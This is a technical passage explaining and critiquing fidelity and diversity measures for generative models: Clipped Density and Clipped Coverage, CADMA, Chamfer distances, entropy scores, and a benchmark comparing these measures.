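### How odd photographs inflated RESFLOW's score

RESFLOW's Density is about two and a half times what a perfect generator should get. To find out why, Salvy and colleagues counted the generated images in each of the 50,000 balls centred on real images. They found none in 48,373 balls and more than 10,000 in each of four others. Those four balls are very large because their centres are outliers: a ship in almost uniform grey, a cat against an object of similar colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand.

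The four photographs can't account for the whole score. With k = 5 and 50,000 generated images, a Density of 2.47 requires a total count of about 617,500, where each image counts once for every ball it lies in. The balls around the four photographs can contribute at most 200,000 of that. Another 148 balls, each containing between 1,001 and 10,000 images, also contributed heavily.

After the radius limit, 49,981 balls were empty and only one contained more than 100 images. Density fell to 0.00 before the cap on sample scores had any effect. Four other CIFAR-10 generators in the same comparison had a Clipped Density of 0.00 or 0.01, so the score can be used to identify poor generators but not to rank them.

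### When bad samples do not lower Clipped Density

A bad sample outside every ball adds nothing to the raw score, so replacing a random share of the output with noise lowers the raw score by that share on average. Salvy and colleagues confirmed the linear decline by mixing noise into real photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and into real music.

The decline need not be linear if the errors are not random. In the ten-point example, the real set's raw score is only 0.8 because the point at 10 scores 0. A generator that puts four points in the cluster and the fifth at 500 also has a raw score of 0.8, so its Clipped Density is 1, because the bad point replaced one that would have scored 0 anyway. Generators may well make more mistakes on rare kinds of data, where the median radius often gives even good samples a low score.

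A generator can also gain a surplus by avoiding sparse regions. For DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, strong guidance raised the ratio in step 3 to 1.62 before it was capped at 1. Salvy and colleagues cap the ratio because a higher value means the generator is targeting only part of the real distribution. But noise could then replace 38% of the guided output without lowering the reported score below 1. Good samples can therefore still offset bad ones, as in Density, although the cap on each sample's score limits the effect.

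### Clipped Coverage

Clipped Coverage starts by counting the generated samples in each real ball, up to k, whereas Coverage requires only one:

raw score = (1/N) Σ_i min(1, (1/k) Σ_j 1[Y_j lies in B(X_i, r(X_i))]).

Here the balls keep their full radii. Every ball contains k real neighbours whatever its size, so k is a reasonable number of generated samples to require in each. An outlier's ball can't dominate the score because it supplies only one of the N terms.

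A perfect generator has a raw score below 1. When the two sets are equal in size, its balls contain k generated samples on average, but a ball with fewer than k loses credit while a ball with more gains nothing. Salvy and colleagues calculate the expected score as follows:

1. Take one real sample and let U be the probability that a new draw from the real distribution lands in its ball.
2. Imagine balls around the same sample that reach each of the other N − 1 real samples. The probabilities inside these balls behave like N − 1 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. U is the k-th smallest, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k, whose mean is k/N.
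3. If the generator is perfect, each of its M samples also lands in the ball with probability U. For a given U, the number of samples in the ball, C, is binomial.
4. Averaging over the possible values of U gives a beta-binomial distribution. With B for the beta function, P(C = j) = (M choose j) · B(k + j, M − j + N − k) / B(k, N − k).
5. The expected raw score is the sum of min(j/k, 1) · P(C = j) over all j.

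As with Coverage, the result is the same for any continuous distribution. For large sets of equal size, it approaches 1 − (2k choose k)/4^k, which is about 0.75 at k = 5.

Now suppose a share x of the output is bad. Salvy and colleagues assume that bad samples lie outside every real ball, so the expected score is that of a perfect generator with only M(1 − x) samples. They compute this value for every possible number of good samples m, from 0 to M. To score a generator, they find the m whose expected raw score matches the observed one and report m/M. For large sets of equal size and k = 5, the expected values are:

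| Share of bad samples | Coverage | Raw score | Clipped Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The paper's formula for the last step, taken literally, is reversed and would give a perfect generator a score of 0. The separate implementation in seqme, a software library for evaluating generated sequences, uses the correct direction.

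The ten-point example has too few points for the calibration to work. With k = 1, the raw score equals Coverage, which in this example exceeds the expected value for a perfect generator, so Clipped Coverage is 1 even though the generator is plainly flawed.

Near a perfect score, the lookup also magnifies random errors. The raw score there changes by only about 0.04 when the share of bad samples changes by 0.1, so the lookup more than doubles any error in the raw score. In tests on ImageNet, the standard deviation of Clipped Coverage shrank like 1/√N and was below 0.01 with 50,000 samples per set. With 1,000 samples from each of two identical 64-dimensional Gaussians, Clipped Coverage was 0.947 instead of 1. Part of that shortfall may come from capping the score at 1, which removes upward errors but not downward ones.

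### What a score of 0.5 means

A score of 0.5 means that the generated set scores the same as a mixture of half real-quality samples and half bad ones, not that half of the generated samples are good. A generator whose samples all get partial credit can have the same Clipped Density as one that produces a mix of perfect images and noise. The seqme documentation is therefore misleading when it describes Clipped Density as the fraction of realistic sequences. Salvy and colleagues found a Clipped Density of 0.06 for a generator of chest X-rays, which is strong evidence of a mismatch with the real data but doesn't imply that a radiologist would reject 94% of the images.

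Clipped Coverage can also give the same score to different failures. Suppose a generator omits half of the real modes and spreads its output over the others in the right proportions. Half of the balls are then empty, and the others contain twice the usual number of samples. With k = 5, the average raw score in the covered half rises from 0.75 to 0.94, so the overall raw score is 0.47. The table's row for 50% bad samples has the same raw score, so Clipped Coverage is 0.5 in both cases. Clipped Density distinguishes them, since it should be about 1 for the missing modes and 0.5 for the bad samples.

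Clipped Coverage can rise as variety falls. Salvy and colleagues scored StyleGAN's bedroom images at several levels of truncation. Moderate truncation raised both scores, because barely covered real samples in dense regions became fully covered. Stronger truncation raised Clipped Density further but lowered Clipped Coverage, as many real samples lost all coverage.

Leaving out a mode that makes up 1% of the real data should lower Clipped Coverage by about 0.01, by the same calculation as for half of the modes. A drop that small is easy to miss in a small sample. To test this kind of failure, Salvy and colleagues added pictures of trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell and Clipped Density stayed stable, as they should. The paper reports sensitivity to a mode with 0.00125% of the real data, but that percentage must be wrong, because it would be a quarter of one image in a set of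 about 20,000.

The scale also depends on the encoder. Two balanced sets of 50,000 music tracks had a Clipped Density of 0.988 and a Clipped Coverage of 0.998. When Salvy and colleagues split the tracks by genre instead, the scores fell only to 0.943 and 0.875. They attribute the small drop to many tracks belonging to several genres. Alternatively, the encoder may not separate genres well, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that a generator covers them all.

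### Pairing samples one to one

Clipped Coverage still lets one generated sample count in many balls. Salvy and colleagues found one generated bedroom image that lay in the neighbourhoods of 64 real photographs. With k = 5, such an image can supply up to a fifth of the credit for each photograph. CADMA prevents this by letting each generated sample support only one real sample.

It starts with balls around the real samples and limits each radius to the mean radius. A real and a generated sample can form a pair if the generated one lies in the real one's ball, and no sample can belong to more than one pair. An exact algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, then finds the largest possible number of pairs. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, CADMA reports three scores:

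- Capacity-aware coverage is the share of real samples that have a partner.
- The dropping score is the share of real samples that have at least one generated sample in their ball but no partner.
- The collapse score is the share of generated samples that lie in at least one real ball but have no partner.

In the ten-point example with k = 1, the mean radius is 2.2, so the ball around 10 runs from 7.8 to 12.2. The points fall into these groups:

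| | Has a partner | In range, but no partner | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real points | 10 and two of 0, 1 and 2 | The remaining one of 0, 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Generated points | 0.4, 1.6 and either 8.5 or 12 | The other of 8.5 and 12 | 6 |
| Share of each set | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Coverage with these balls is 0.8, which splits into a capacity-aware coverage of 0.6 and a dropping score of 0.2, because the generated points at 0.4 and 1.6 can pair with only two of the three real points around them. The collapse score is also 0.2, because the outlier at 10 has two generated points in its ball and can pair with only one. Limiting the radius to the mean excludes the point at 6 but still counts a point near the outlier. The median radius would have excluded all three generated points.

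### Reading the dropping and collapse scores

The name "dropping score" is misleading when a mode disappears completely. Real samples with no generated samples in range lower capacity-aware coverage but do not count towards the dropping score, which measures only regions with some generated samples, but too few. The next table gives approximate values for four simple generators, assuming large sets, well-separated modes and a k large enough for CADMA's pairing to work well. The clipped scores use k = 5.

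| Generator | Clipped Density | Clipped Coverage | Capacity-aware coverage | Dropping | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half noise, half perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half of the modes missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two equal modes produced 90% and 10% of the time | 1 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An evaluator who relied on the dropping score's name alone would misdiagnose both generators, because the score is 0 for the one with missing modes and 0.5 for the one that produces noise but omits nothing.

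CADMA's experiments show the same pattern. In the test with seven Gaussian modes, the collapse score rose as samples moved from six modes into the seventh, while the dropping score rose at first and then fell when the six modes disappeared. When photographs from four unrelated CIFAR-10 classes replaced part of the generated set in another test, the dropping score rose at first, but the collapse score hardly changed because the unrelated images lay outside the real balls.

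The dropping and collapse scores are not independent. Capacity-aware coverage, the dropping score and the share of real samples out of range add up to 1, as do capacity-aware coverage, the collapse score and the share of generated samples out of range. If every sample is in range, the two scores are equal, as in the last row of the table, because a local shortage in one place means an equal surplus elsewhere. Reporting both out-of-range shares therefore helps. The real share is the fraction of real samples that the generator misses entirely, and the generated share is the fraction of its output that lies outside the estimated real support.

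The value of 0.6 in the last row also appeared on the precision-recall curve for the same example, at λ = 1. The two values agree because the number of possible pairs in a small region is limited by whichever set has fewer samples there. Adding up these smaller counts over all regions estimates Σ min(P, Q), which is both precision and recall at λ = 1. Clipped Coverage should approach the same quantity as k grows, provided the balls remain small. Because this value can't separate fidelity from diversity, an evaluator also needs Clipped Density or CADMA's other scores.

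This argument is only heuristic. Salvy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how their scores behave as the number of samples goes to infinity. Their formula gives the expected raw score only when the distributions are identical or when the bad samples lie outside every ball. For other errors, nobody has proved what the two clipped scores converge to.

### Neighbourhood size and set size

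CADMA needs a much larger k than the other measures. Even if two sets come from the same distribution, small regions contain unequal numbers of real and generated samples by chance, so some samples are left unmatched. On CIFAR-10 sets with matching class proportions, scores were too low for small k but stable for k between 40 and 80, a range that includes the default of 70.

A large k makes small modes harder to detect. If a mode contains 70 or fewer real samples, the ball around each one must extend outside the mode to include 70 neighbours, unless its radius is capped at the mean. CADMA's evaluation of ImageNet generators used 25 real images per class and set k to 20. This k fits within a class but is below the range in which the CIFAR-10 scores were stable, so a perfect generator might score noticeably less than 1.

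The pairing also requires real and generated sets of equal size. With half as many generated samples as real ones, capacity-aware coverage cannot exceed 0.5, even for a perfect generator. For unequal sets, CADMA recommends drawing several equal-sized subsets and averaging the scores.

Clipped Coverage can handle real and generated sets of unequal size because its formula includes both sizes, although seqme rejects unequal sets by default. But the lookup becomes unreliable when generated samples greatly outnumber real ones. With five times as many generated samples as real ones and k = 5, the expected raw score is 0.997 for a perfect generator and 0.993 when a fifth of its output is bad. An error of about 0.004 in the raw score could therefore change Clipped Coverage by 0.2.

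Pairing adds little computing time. With 50,000 samples in each set, CADMA took 193 seconds, and finding the pairs and computing the scores took less than two of those. Clipped Coverage took 238 seconds on the same machine. Their accuracy was also similar in CADMA's own tests, with average errors of 0.027 for capacity-aware coverage and 0.035 for Clipped Coverage.

CADMA can also show the samples behind each score. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, it listed red cars among the surplus images, ostrich-like birds among the under-supplied ones, and roosters and old aircraft among the real images with nothing in range. The balls alone determine which real images have nothing in range, but the other two lists depend partly on which pairs the algorithm chooses. In the ten-point example, the real point without a partner could be 0, 1 or 2, and the scores would be the same. Patterns across many listed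 images are therefore more informative than any single image.

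## Measures without a support: nearest-neighbour distances and entropies

CADMA and the clipped scores still draw a ball around each real sample and count what falls inside. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist et al.) instead reports average distances between the real and generated samples. These distances detect errors that the balls miss, but they are hard to interpret without a reference value. Entropy-based scores take logarithms of similar distances and subtract a reference value.

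### Averaging the distances

With the same notation as before,

Chamfer-Fidelity = (1/M) Σ_j min_i ‖Y_j − X_i‖

Chamfer-Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i min_j ‖X_i − Y_j‖.

The first is the average distance from a generated sample to its nearest real one, and the second is the average distance from a real sample to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. A more general version averages the distances to the k nearest samples.

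In the ten-point example, the generated points are 0.4, 0.4, 3, 1.5 and 2 away from their nearest real points, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 1.46. The real points are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 1.4 and 1.5 away from their nearest generated points, so Chamfer-Coverage is 0.86. The point at 6, which improved precision accepts, contributes most to Chamfer-Fidelity.

The name comes from 3D vision, where the Chamfer distance compares two clouds of points by adding up the nearest-neighbour distances in both directions. Researchers who generate 3D shapes already used Chamfer-Coverage, with each shape as one sample, but they called it "minimum matching distance" and used it to measure quality. *PointFlow* (2019) objects that a set of mostly bad shapes can still get a good value if it includes one good shape per mode, because the bad ones are rarely the nearest neighbour of a real shape. *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion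 Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (Bastico, Ryckelynck and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection. Reporting the two directions separately solves this problem, since every bad sample counts towards Chamfer-Fidelity.

The calculation took 4 seconds for 100,000 real and 100,000 generated embeddings, compared with 26 seconds for FID and 52 for improved precision and recall.

### The case against balls

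Vashist and colleagues begin with two sets of points in the plane. The real set consists of the five corners of a regular pentagon. The generated set consists of the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees, plus its centre. With k = 1, improved precision, improved recall, Coverage, symPrecision and symRecall are all 1, and Density is 2.5. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

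The Chamfer distances are about 0.72 and 0.66, and Vashist and colleagues conclude that only their measure detects the difference. But two finite samples from the same continuous distribution would also have distances above zero. Each real corner is 1.18 from its nearest real neighbour, so the generated points are closer to the real points than the real points are to each other. An evaluator who used the real spacing as a reference would find nothing wrong.

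The earlier test with 5,000 damaged photographs, in which improved precision stayed at 1.00, is stronger evidence. As the noise increased, Density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18, while Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. The test used k = 3, so at least two of the three distances for each damaged copy were to photographs other than its original. Much of the 31.4 is therefore probably the normal spacing between photographs.

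The third test is the earlier comparison of 10,000 real ImageNet images with other real images, which serve as the "generated" set. The last column below gives the expected value from the formula for Coverage at k = 1 and was not part of the test.

| "Generated" images | Improved recall | Chamfer-Coverage | Expected Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 10.57 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.49 | 9.90 | 0.75 |
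| 50,000 | 0.50 | 9.56 | 0.83 |

Vashist and colleagues argue that a diversity score should improve here, because a denser set leaves each real image with a closer neighbour. Improved recall does not rise, since the generated balls shrink as the set grows. Coverage also uses balls but would improve a lot, so the problem is not common to all ball-based scores. It is debatable whether a score should improve at all, since the "generator" is equally good in all three rows and only the number of samples changes.

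Three further tests kept the generated set at 50,000 real images and changed its composition, with k = 3:

| Change to the generated set | Improved recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 10.09 |
| 100 of the 1,000 classes make up 90% of the images | 0.74 | 11.14 |
| 10,000 different images, five copies of each | 0.00 | 10.53 |
| 900 of the 1,000 classes missing | 0.36 | 12.99 |

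Chamfer-Coverage got worse each time, as it should, and Chamfer-Fidelity stayed between 11.15 and 11.26. Improved recall moved the wrong way when a few classes dominated. With five copies of each image, it fell to zero because each image's third-nearest neighbour was an identical copy, so every ball had a radius of zero.

### What the distances mean

The same two sets of 10,000 real images have a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.65 with Inception-v3, 31.83 with the largest DINOv2 encoder and 40.50 with the smallest. Vashist and colleagues show that Chamfer-Coverage falls by 9% to 14% with every encoder as the set grows from 10,000 to 50,000 images. This supports using the measure with different encoders, but it doesn't show whether a Chamfer-Fidelity of 31.83 is good. When they rank ImageNet generators, they rescale each embedding to length 1, which limits the distance to 2, but they include no score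 for real images.

The number of samples can affect the score as much as some serious faults in the generator. In the test with real images, using 10,000 images instead of 50,000 raised Chamfer-Coverage by 11%, about as much as letting a tenth of the classes take up 90% of the output. Two generators' scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same set sizes for both.

With unlimited samples, Chamfer-Fidelity would approach the average distance from a generated sample to the real support, and Chamfer-Coverage the average distance from a real sample to the generated support, even though the method never estimates a support. If the real data had two equally common modes and a generator produced them 90% and 10% of the time, both distances would be 0. The measure detects wrong proportions only because finite samples leave gaps.

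A generator that favours typical samples can do better than the obvious reference value, which is the distance between two sets of real samples. The same can happen with improved precision. With Inception-v3, k = 1 and 10,000 images per set, the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 and 10.65 for real images in two comparisons.

In high dimensions, this effect can make even the diversity score favour complete collapse. In the earlier example, 10,000 real samples are spread over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. A perfect generator with 10,000 samples would get about 1.33 for both Chamfer distances, while a generator that always produced the centre would get 1.00 for both. This happens only above roughly 50 dimensions. On ImageNet, Chamfer-Coverage falls with set size at a rate typical of data with about 16 dimensions, where the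 perfect generator would score much better.

### Outliers and copies

Bastico and colleagues list vulnerability to outliers among the known weaknesses of the Chamfer distance, and in the ten-point example it affects both Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage. Deleting the outlier at 10 from the real points raises Chamfer-Fidelity from 1.46 to 3.66, because the generated points at 8.5 and 12 lose their nearest real neighbour. If the generator produces only 0.4 and 1.6, Chamfer-Coverage is 2.24, and the outlier contributes three quarters of that.

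Unlike with improved recall, a stray generated point does not improve the diversity score. Adding a point at 20 to that generator leaves Chamfer-Coverage at 2.24 but raises Chamfer-Fidelity from 0.4 to 3.6, and a point at 200 would raise it to 63.6. One moderate outlier hardly matters among thousands of samples, since a distance ten times the usual one changes an average over 10,000 samples by about 0.1%. Vashist and colleagues did not test the measure with outliers.

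They also did not test it with copies of the reference images, which would get a perfect 0 for both distances at k = 1. Their results suggest that even poor copies do well. When they repeated the noise test on ImageNet with Inception-v3 and k = 3, the most damaged copies had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.57. New ImageNet photographs had 11.21 with the same encoder and k, even though they were compared with a reference set twice as large, which shortens the distances. By this measure, visibly damaged copies are more realistic than new photographs. Their ranking of generators uses reference images from the training set, so memorized images could improve a generator's score there too.

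Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, train a generator to minimize almost the same quantity, the squared distance from each real example to its nearest generated sample. They acknowledge that a model with unlimited capacity would then memorize its training data, as it would under maximum likelihood. Li also helped propose the Chamfer measure. The ranking includes no generator trained this way, but Chamfer-Coverage would give such a model an advantage.

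### From distances to entropies

Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, use three scores. Let p and q be the densities of the real and generated distributions, and let E_P and E_Q be averages over real and generated samples:

- Precision cross-entropy: PCE = E_Q[−log p] − E_P[−log p]
- Recall cross-entropy: RCE = E_P[−log q] − E_P[−log p]
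- Recall entropy: RE = E_Q[−log q] − E_P[−log p]

The term −log p is large where real data are rare, so PCE is high when the generator often produces samples there. RCE is high when real samples lie where the generator rarely produces anything. RE compares only how spread out the two distributions are, not where they lie. Subtracting the entropy of the real data makes all three scores 0 when the distributions are identical.

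RCE is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, the quantity that maximum likelihood training minimizes. The divergence in the other direction equals PCE − RE. Fox and colleagues split it into these two terms because it rises both when the generator's output is too narrow and when it is too wide.

The densities are unknown, so the method estimates them from distances. If D is the distance from a point x to its k-th nearest real sample, a ball of radius D around x contains about k of the N real samples. The density at x is then roughly k/(NcD^d), where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The estimator takes the logarithm of this expression and replaces log k with a slightly smaller number, the digamma function of k, to reduce bias. Most terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving for large sets

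PCE is approximately the average log distance from a generated sample to its k-th nearest real neighbour, minus the average log distance from a real sample to its k-th nearest neighbour in the real set, all multiplied by d.

For sets of equal size, RCE and RE have the same form, but RCE replaces the first average with the average log distance from real samples to generated ones, and RE replaces it with the average log distance between generated samples. Multiplying every embedding by 10 changes none of the scores, which solves one of the problems with the Chamfer distances. The logarithm also reduces the effect of distant outliers, but doesn't remove it. For the ten points with k = 1, PCE is −0.09, slightly better than a perfect generator's score, and deleting the real outlier raises it to 0.92.

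With image embeddings, the factor d magnifies small changes in distance. Fox and colleagues use a DINOv2 encoder with 1,024 dimensions, so making every distance 1% longer adds about 10 to PCE. The full formulas also correct for the number of samples, but the correction assumes that the data fill all 1,024 dimensions. With the same encoder, Vashist and colleagues used real images in place of generated ones and found that the distance from real images to their nearest neighbours in this second set fell by 13% when the set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images. That would lower RCE by about 140, and the correction would add back only 1.6. These scores therefore also require sets of equal size.

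### Missing modes and shrunken modes

Fox and colleagues want to distinguish a generator that omits whole kinds of data from one that makes every kind but with too little variation within each. They call the second failure mode shrinkage. The next table gives exact scores for data with equally common, well-separated Gaussian modes in ten dimensions:

| Generator | PCE | RCE | RE |
|---|---|---|---|
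| Identical to the real data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the modes missing | 0 | Infinite | −0.69 |
| Every mode half as wide | −3.75 | 8.07 | −6.93 |
| Every mode with 2.5 times the variance | 7.50 | 1.58 | 4.58 |

In practice, the estimated RCE is large but finite when modes are missing, and it depends on how far the missing modes are from the others. RCE also rises when modes shrink, so RCE alone can't distinguish the two failures. When RCE is high, an RE near 0 suggests missing modes, and a strongly negative RE suggests shrunken ones.

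In this example, a generator that always produces the centre of a mode gets the lowest possible PCE, −5, so a PCE below 0 does not mean that a generator is better than a perfect one. A high RE is not necessarily good either, because widely scattered noise also raises it.

Two experiments on ImageNet generators gave the expected pattern. In the first, Fox and colleagues increased the guidance of DiT-XL-2 to reduce the variety within each class. PCE and RE fell, while RCE, Coverage and Recall Cover changed only slightly. In the second, they removed the generated images 100 classes at a time until 100 of the 1,000 classes remained. RCE, Coverage and Recall Cover changed substantially, while PCE and RE stayed roughly constant.

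Fox and colleagues also suggest treating a very negative PCE for a single image as a sign of memorization, but k = 5, the value in their main experiments, is poorly suited to this. The fifth-nearest real image to an exact copy is the original's fourth-nearest neighbour, so the distance is only slightly shorter than usual. With k = 1, the distance would be 0 and the copy would be obvious.

### Density and Coverage as density ratios

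The same reasoning gives a new interpretation of Density and Coverage. The ball around a real sample contains k real neighbours and some number of generated samples. If the real and generated sets are the same size, the number of generated samples in the ball divided by k estimates q/p, the ratio of generated to real density at that point. Density is the average of this estimate over the real samples.

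The average of q/p over the real distribution is the integral of q wherever p is above zero, which is Q(supp P), the ideal precision. Fox and colleagues set it equal to 1, which is correct if the generator never leaves the real support. With enough samples, Density should therefore approach 1 for any two Gaussians. Fox and colleagues checked this with two clearly different Gaussians in two dimensions. Density rose from 0.69 with 10,000 samples towards 1 with 1.5 million, while Precision Cover stayed within 0.015 of its starting value. In high dimensions, Density cannot get close to this limit in practice, as in Park and Kim's test, where it reached nearly 1,000.

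Coverage applies a threshold to the ratio instead of averaging it. Since one generated sample is enough to cover a ball, Coverage roughly estimates the share of real data where q/p is at least 1/k. The threshold isn't sharp, because whether a generated sample lands in a given ball is partly random. At k = 5, Coverage still counts 38% of the real samples as covered in regions that the generator produces at a tenth of their real frequency.

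Precision Cover also uses a threshold, but on p/q at the generated samples, so it falls when realistic samples crowd together, as it did in the guidance experiment. PCE avoids this problem because it uses only the real density at each generated sample.

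## How the measures fare on the same controlled tests

Researchers who propose a measure usually test it on the failure it was designed to fix. To see whether such measures also work on other papers' tests, Räisä and colleagues gathered the published tests into one benchmark, added some of their own and ran six pairs of measures through all of them. The best measure, Density, passed 18 of 30 checks. Two papers from 2026 made further comparisons, and in both, the paper's own new measures did best. The three comparisons are hard to combine because they use different criteria for how a diversity score should behave when a generator gets the proportions of the data wrong.

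### The 2025 benchmark

Räisä and colleagues start from six requirements for a measure:

1. It measures something useful in itself, gives interpretable information about how the two sets differ, or correlates with a useful quantity that is impractical to measure.
2. It has few settings, and their effects are clear.
3. It needs no more real data than the user has. The benchmark sets the limit at 1,000 samples.
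4. It has clear lower and upper bounds.
5. It stays the same under changes that don't affect quality, such as converting a column from metres to feet.
6. It runs in a reasonable time.

The team used running time only to decide which measures to include, and left out TopP&R because it was too slow on their laptop. They also left out precision-recall curves because they wanted measures that produce a single number.

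The checks for the other five requirements use fourteen settings, all with artificial data for which the right behaviour is known. Five settings compare Gaussians that differ in one respect, such as the mean or the standard deviation. Others drop, invent or merge modes, or use simple shapes such as overlapping cubes. Two settings imitate columns common in tables, one with a few extremely large values and one of whole numbers.

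A program decides whether a measure passes, using its average score over ten runs. In the test that shifts one Gaussian past another, for instance, the score must follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks where the distributions coincide and is at least 0.2 lower at the largest shifts in both directions. A separate check on the end points requires the score to be within 0.05 of 1 where the distributions coincide and within 0.05 of 0 at the largest shifts. The measure has to pass in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

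Each measure faces 14 checks on behaviour, 13 on end points and one each on settings, data and invariance. Counting the passes in the published results gives:

| Measure | Behaviour (of 14) | End points (of 13) | Other (of 3) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fidelity* | | | | |
| Density | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| P-precision | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Improved precision | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Integrated α-precision | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
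| Precision Cover | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| symPrecision | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| *Diversity* | | | | |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Recall Cover | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| P-recall | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Improved recall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated β-recall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| symRecall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

P-precision passes the most behaviour checks but only two end-point checks. Its score usually moves in the right direction, so it can help rank generators, but a single value is hard to interpret. Density does equally well on both kinds of check.

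The totals exaggerate some differences between the measures. Nine of the 13 end-point checks include a case where the real and generated distributions are identical and the score must be at least 0.95, so a measure that scores lower in that case can fail all nine for the same reason. P-precision and improved precision both score below 0.95 there, whereas Density and Coverage have expected values of 1 and about 0.97.

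For some measures, the best achievable score also changes with the dimension. In 64 dimensions, the highest integrated α-precision was around 0.5, a value that indicated poor data in the lower-dimensional tests. The network may have fitted its 1,000 training samples too closely.

Two of the benchmark's three authors, Boris van Breugel and Mihaela van der Schaar, co-wrote the paper that introduced α-precision and β-recall. The results show no sign of favouritism, since the two integrated scores passed only 11 and 9 checks.

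### Checks that every measure fails

All six fidelity measures fail the same seven checks. All six diversity measures fail those seven and two more.

In one of the shared failures, the real and generated data differ in a single column, whose means are six standard deviations apart, while up to 1,000 other columns have identical distributions. The difference would be obvious in a plot of that column. With 1,000 other columns, however, the average squared distance is 2,002 between two real samples and 2,038 between a real and a generated one. These squared distances have a standard deviation of about 90, so the extra 36 is small by comparison, and many generated samples still fall inside the balls around real samples. Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing. Räisä and colleagues suspect that their network learned an embedding in which the difference remained visible.

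Three more failures come from two tests with overlapping cubes. The cubes share a fifth of their volume, so fidelity and diversity should both be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, shifting one cube by only 0.025 along each side of length 1 produces this overlap. The total shift is 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart, so nearest-neighbour scores barely differ from those for identical cubes. No measure came close to 0.2 in every number of dimensions tested. When both sets grew, none had settled by 1,000 samples, and many were still changing at around 10,000.

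Every measure also fails both checks on rounding, in which one set contains Gaussian values and the other contains similar values rounded to whole numbers. Most of these failures occur only when the values range over thousands. At that range, the 1,000 samples are about 2.5 units apart even where they are densest, and rounding moves each by at most 0.5. A user can find this fault more easily by checking whether the values include fractions.

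The last of the seven is the end-point check for generators with the wrong standard deviation, one of the tests in which Density reached around 200.

The diversity measures also don't stabilise when only the generated set grows, and they fail the behaviour check in the merged-modes test, where one wide generated mode replaces two real ones. Räisä and colleagues accept either of two results in this test, provided the measure behaves the same way in every dimension. A "high" score stays level (varies by at most 0.05) because the wide mode still covers the real data, and a "low" score falls (by at least 0.2) because few generated samples land where the real data are densest. By the formula for under-produced regions, Coverage should drop from 0.97 to about 0.86 in one dimension. That drop is too large to count as level and too small to count as falling, so this failure depends partly on the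 chosen thresholds.

### Advice for users

Räisä and colleagues turn the results into a checklist, which recommends different measures for different concerns:

| What the user needs | Advice |
|---|---|
| To judge whether a generator is good enough, not just better than another | No measure is suitable |
| To detect dropped, invented or merged modes | Prefer improved precision, P-precision and P-recall |
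| Robustness to outliers | Avoid improved precision, improved recall and symPrecision |
| To tell apart two surfaces that lie close together | Prefer symPrecision, integrated α-precision and symRecall |
| To tell apart complex shapes, such as a sphere and a doughnut around it | Avoid Precision Cover; prefer integrated β-recall |
| To find a difference in one column among many, or between whole numbers and fractions | No measure is suitable |

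They recommend computing all the remaining measures, if there are several, and checking whether the conclusions agree. They also warn that data preparation choices, such as how to handle missing values, can change the size of a data set and therefore its scores.

Only P-precision and P-recall suit a user who worries about both modes and outliers. Their end points are poor, so the user can compare generators with them but can't tell whether the best one is adequate.

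When Salvy and colleagues re-ran the benchmark with the original code, seven results changed. The code derives its random seeds from a Python function whose output differs between sessions. Integrated β-recall, which the checklist recommends for complex shapes, now failed both checks on the sphere and the doughnut. Density dropped from 18 passes to 17. A difference of one or two passes between measures is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

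### Objections to the benchmark

Real data are more complicated than Gaussians and cubes, so a measure might fail on artificial data and still work in practice. Räisä and colleagues reply that artificial data let them isolate one problem at a time and know the right answer. They also argue that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in harder ones. This argument is strong for faults that also appear with real data, such as improved precision's low scores when comparing two sets of real ImageNet photographs. It is weaker for the 64-dimensional cubes, because nobody has shown that image embeddings differ in a similar way.

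Räisä and colleagues accept that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed, but argue that a great many would have to be removed before any measure passed nearly all the rest. Excluding the checks that every fidelity measure fails improves Density's result to 18 passes out of 23. Coverage and Recall Cover each pass 13 of the 21 diversity checks that at least one diversity measure passes. Even so, every measure fails several checks that a competitor passes.

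The team agrees that an imperfect measure can be useful, and does not want reviewers to reject new measures for failing a few checks. It worries that real data may contain several of the tested problems at once, and that any one of them could make a score uninformative.

### How the clipped scores do on the benchmark

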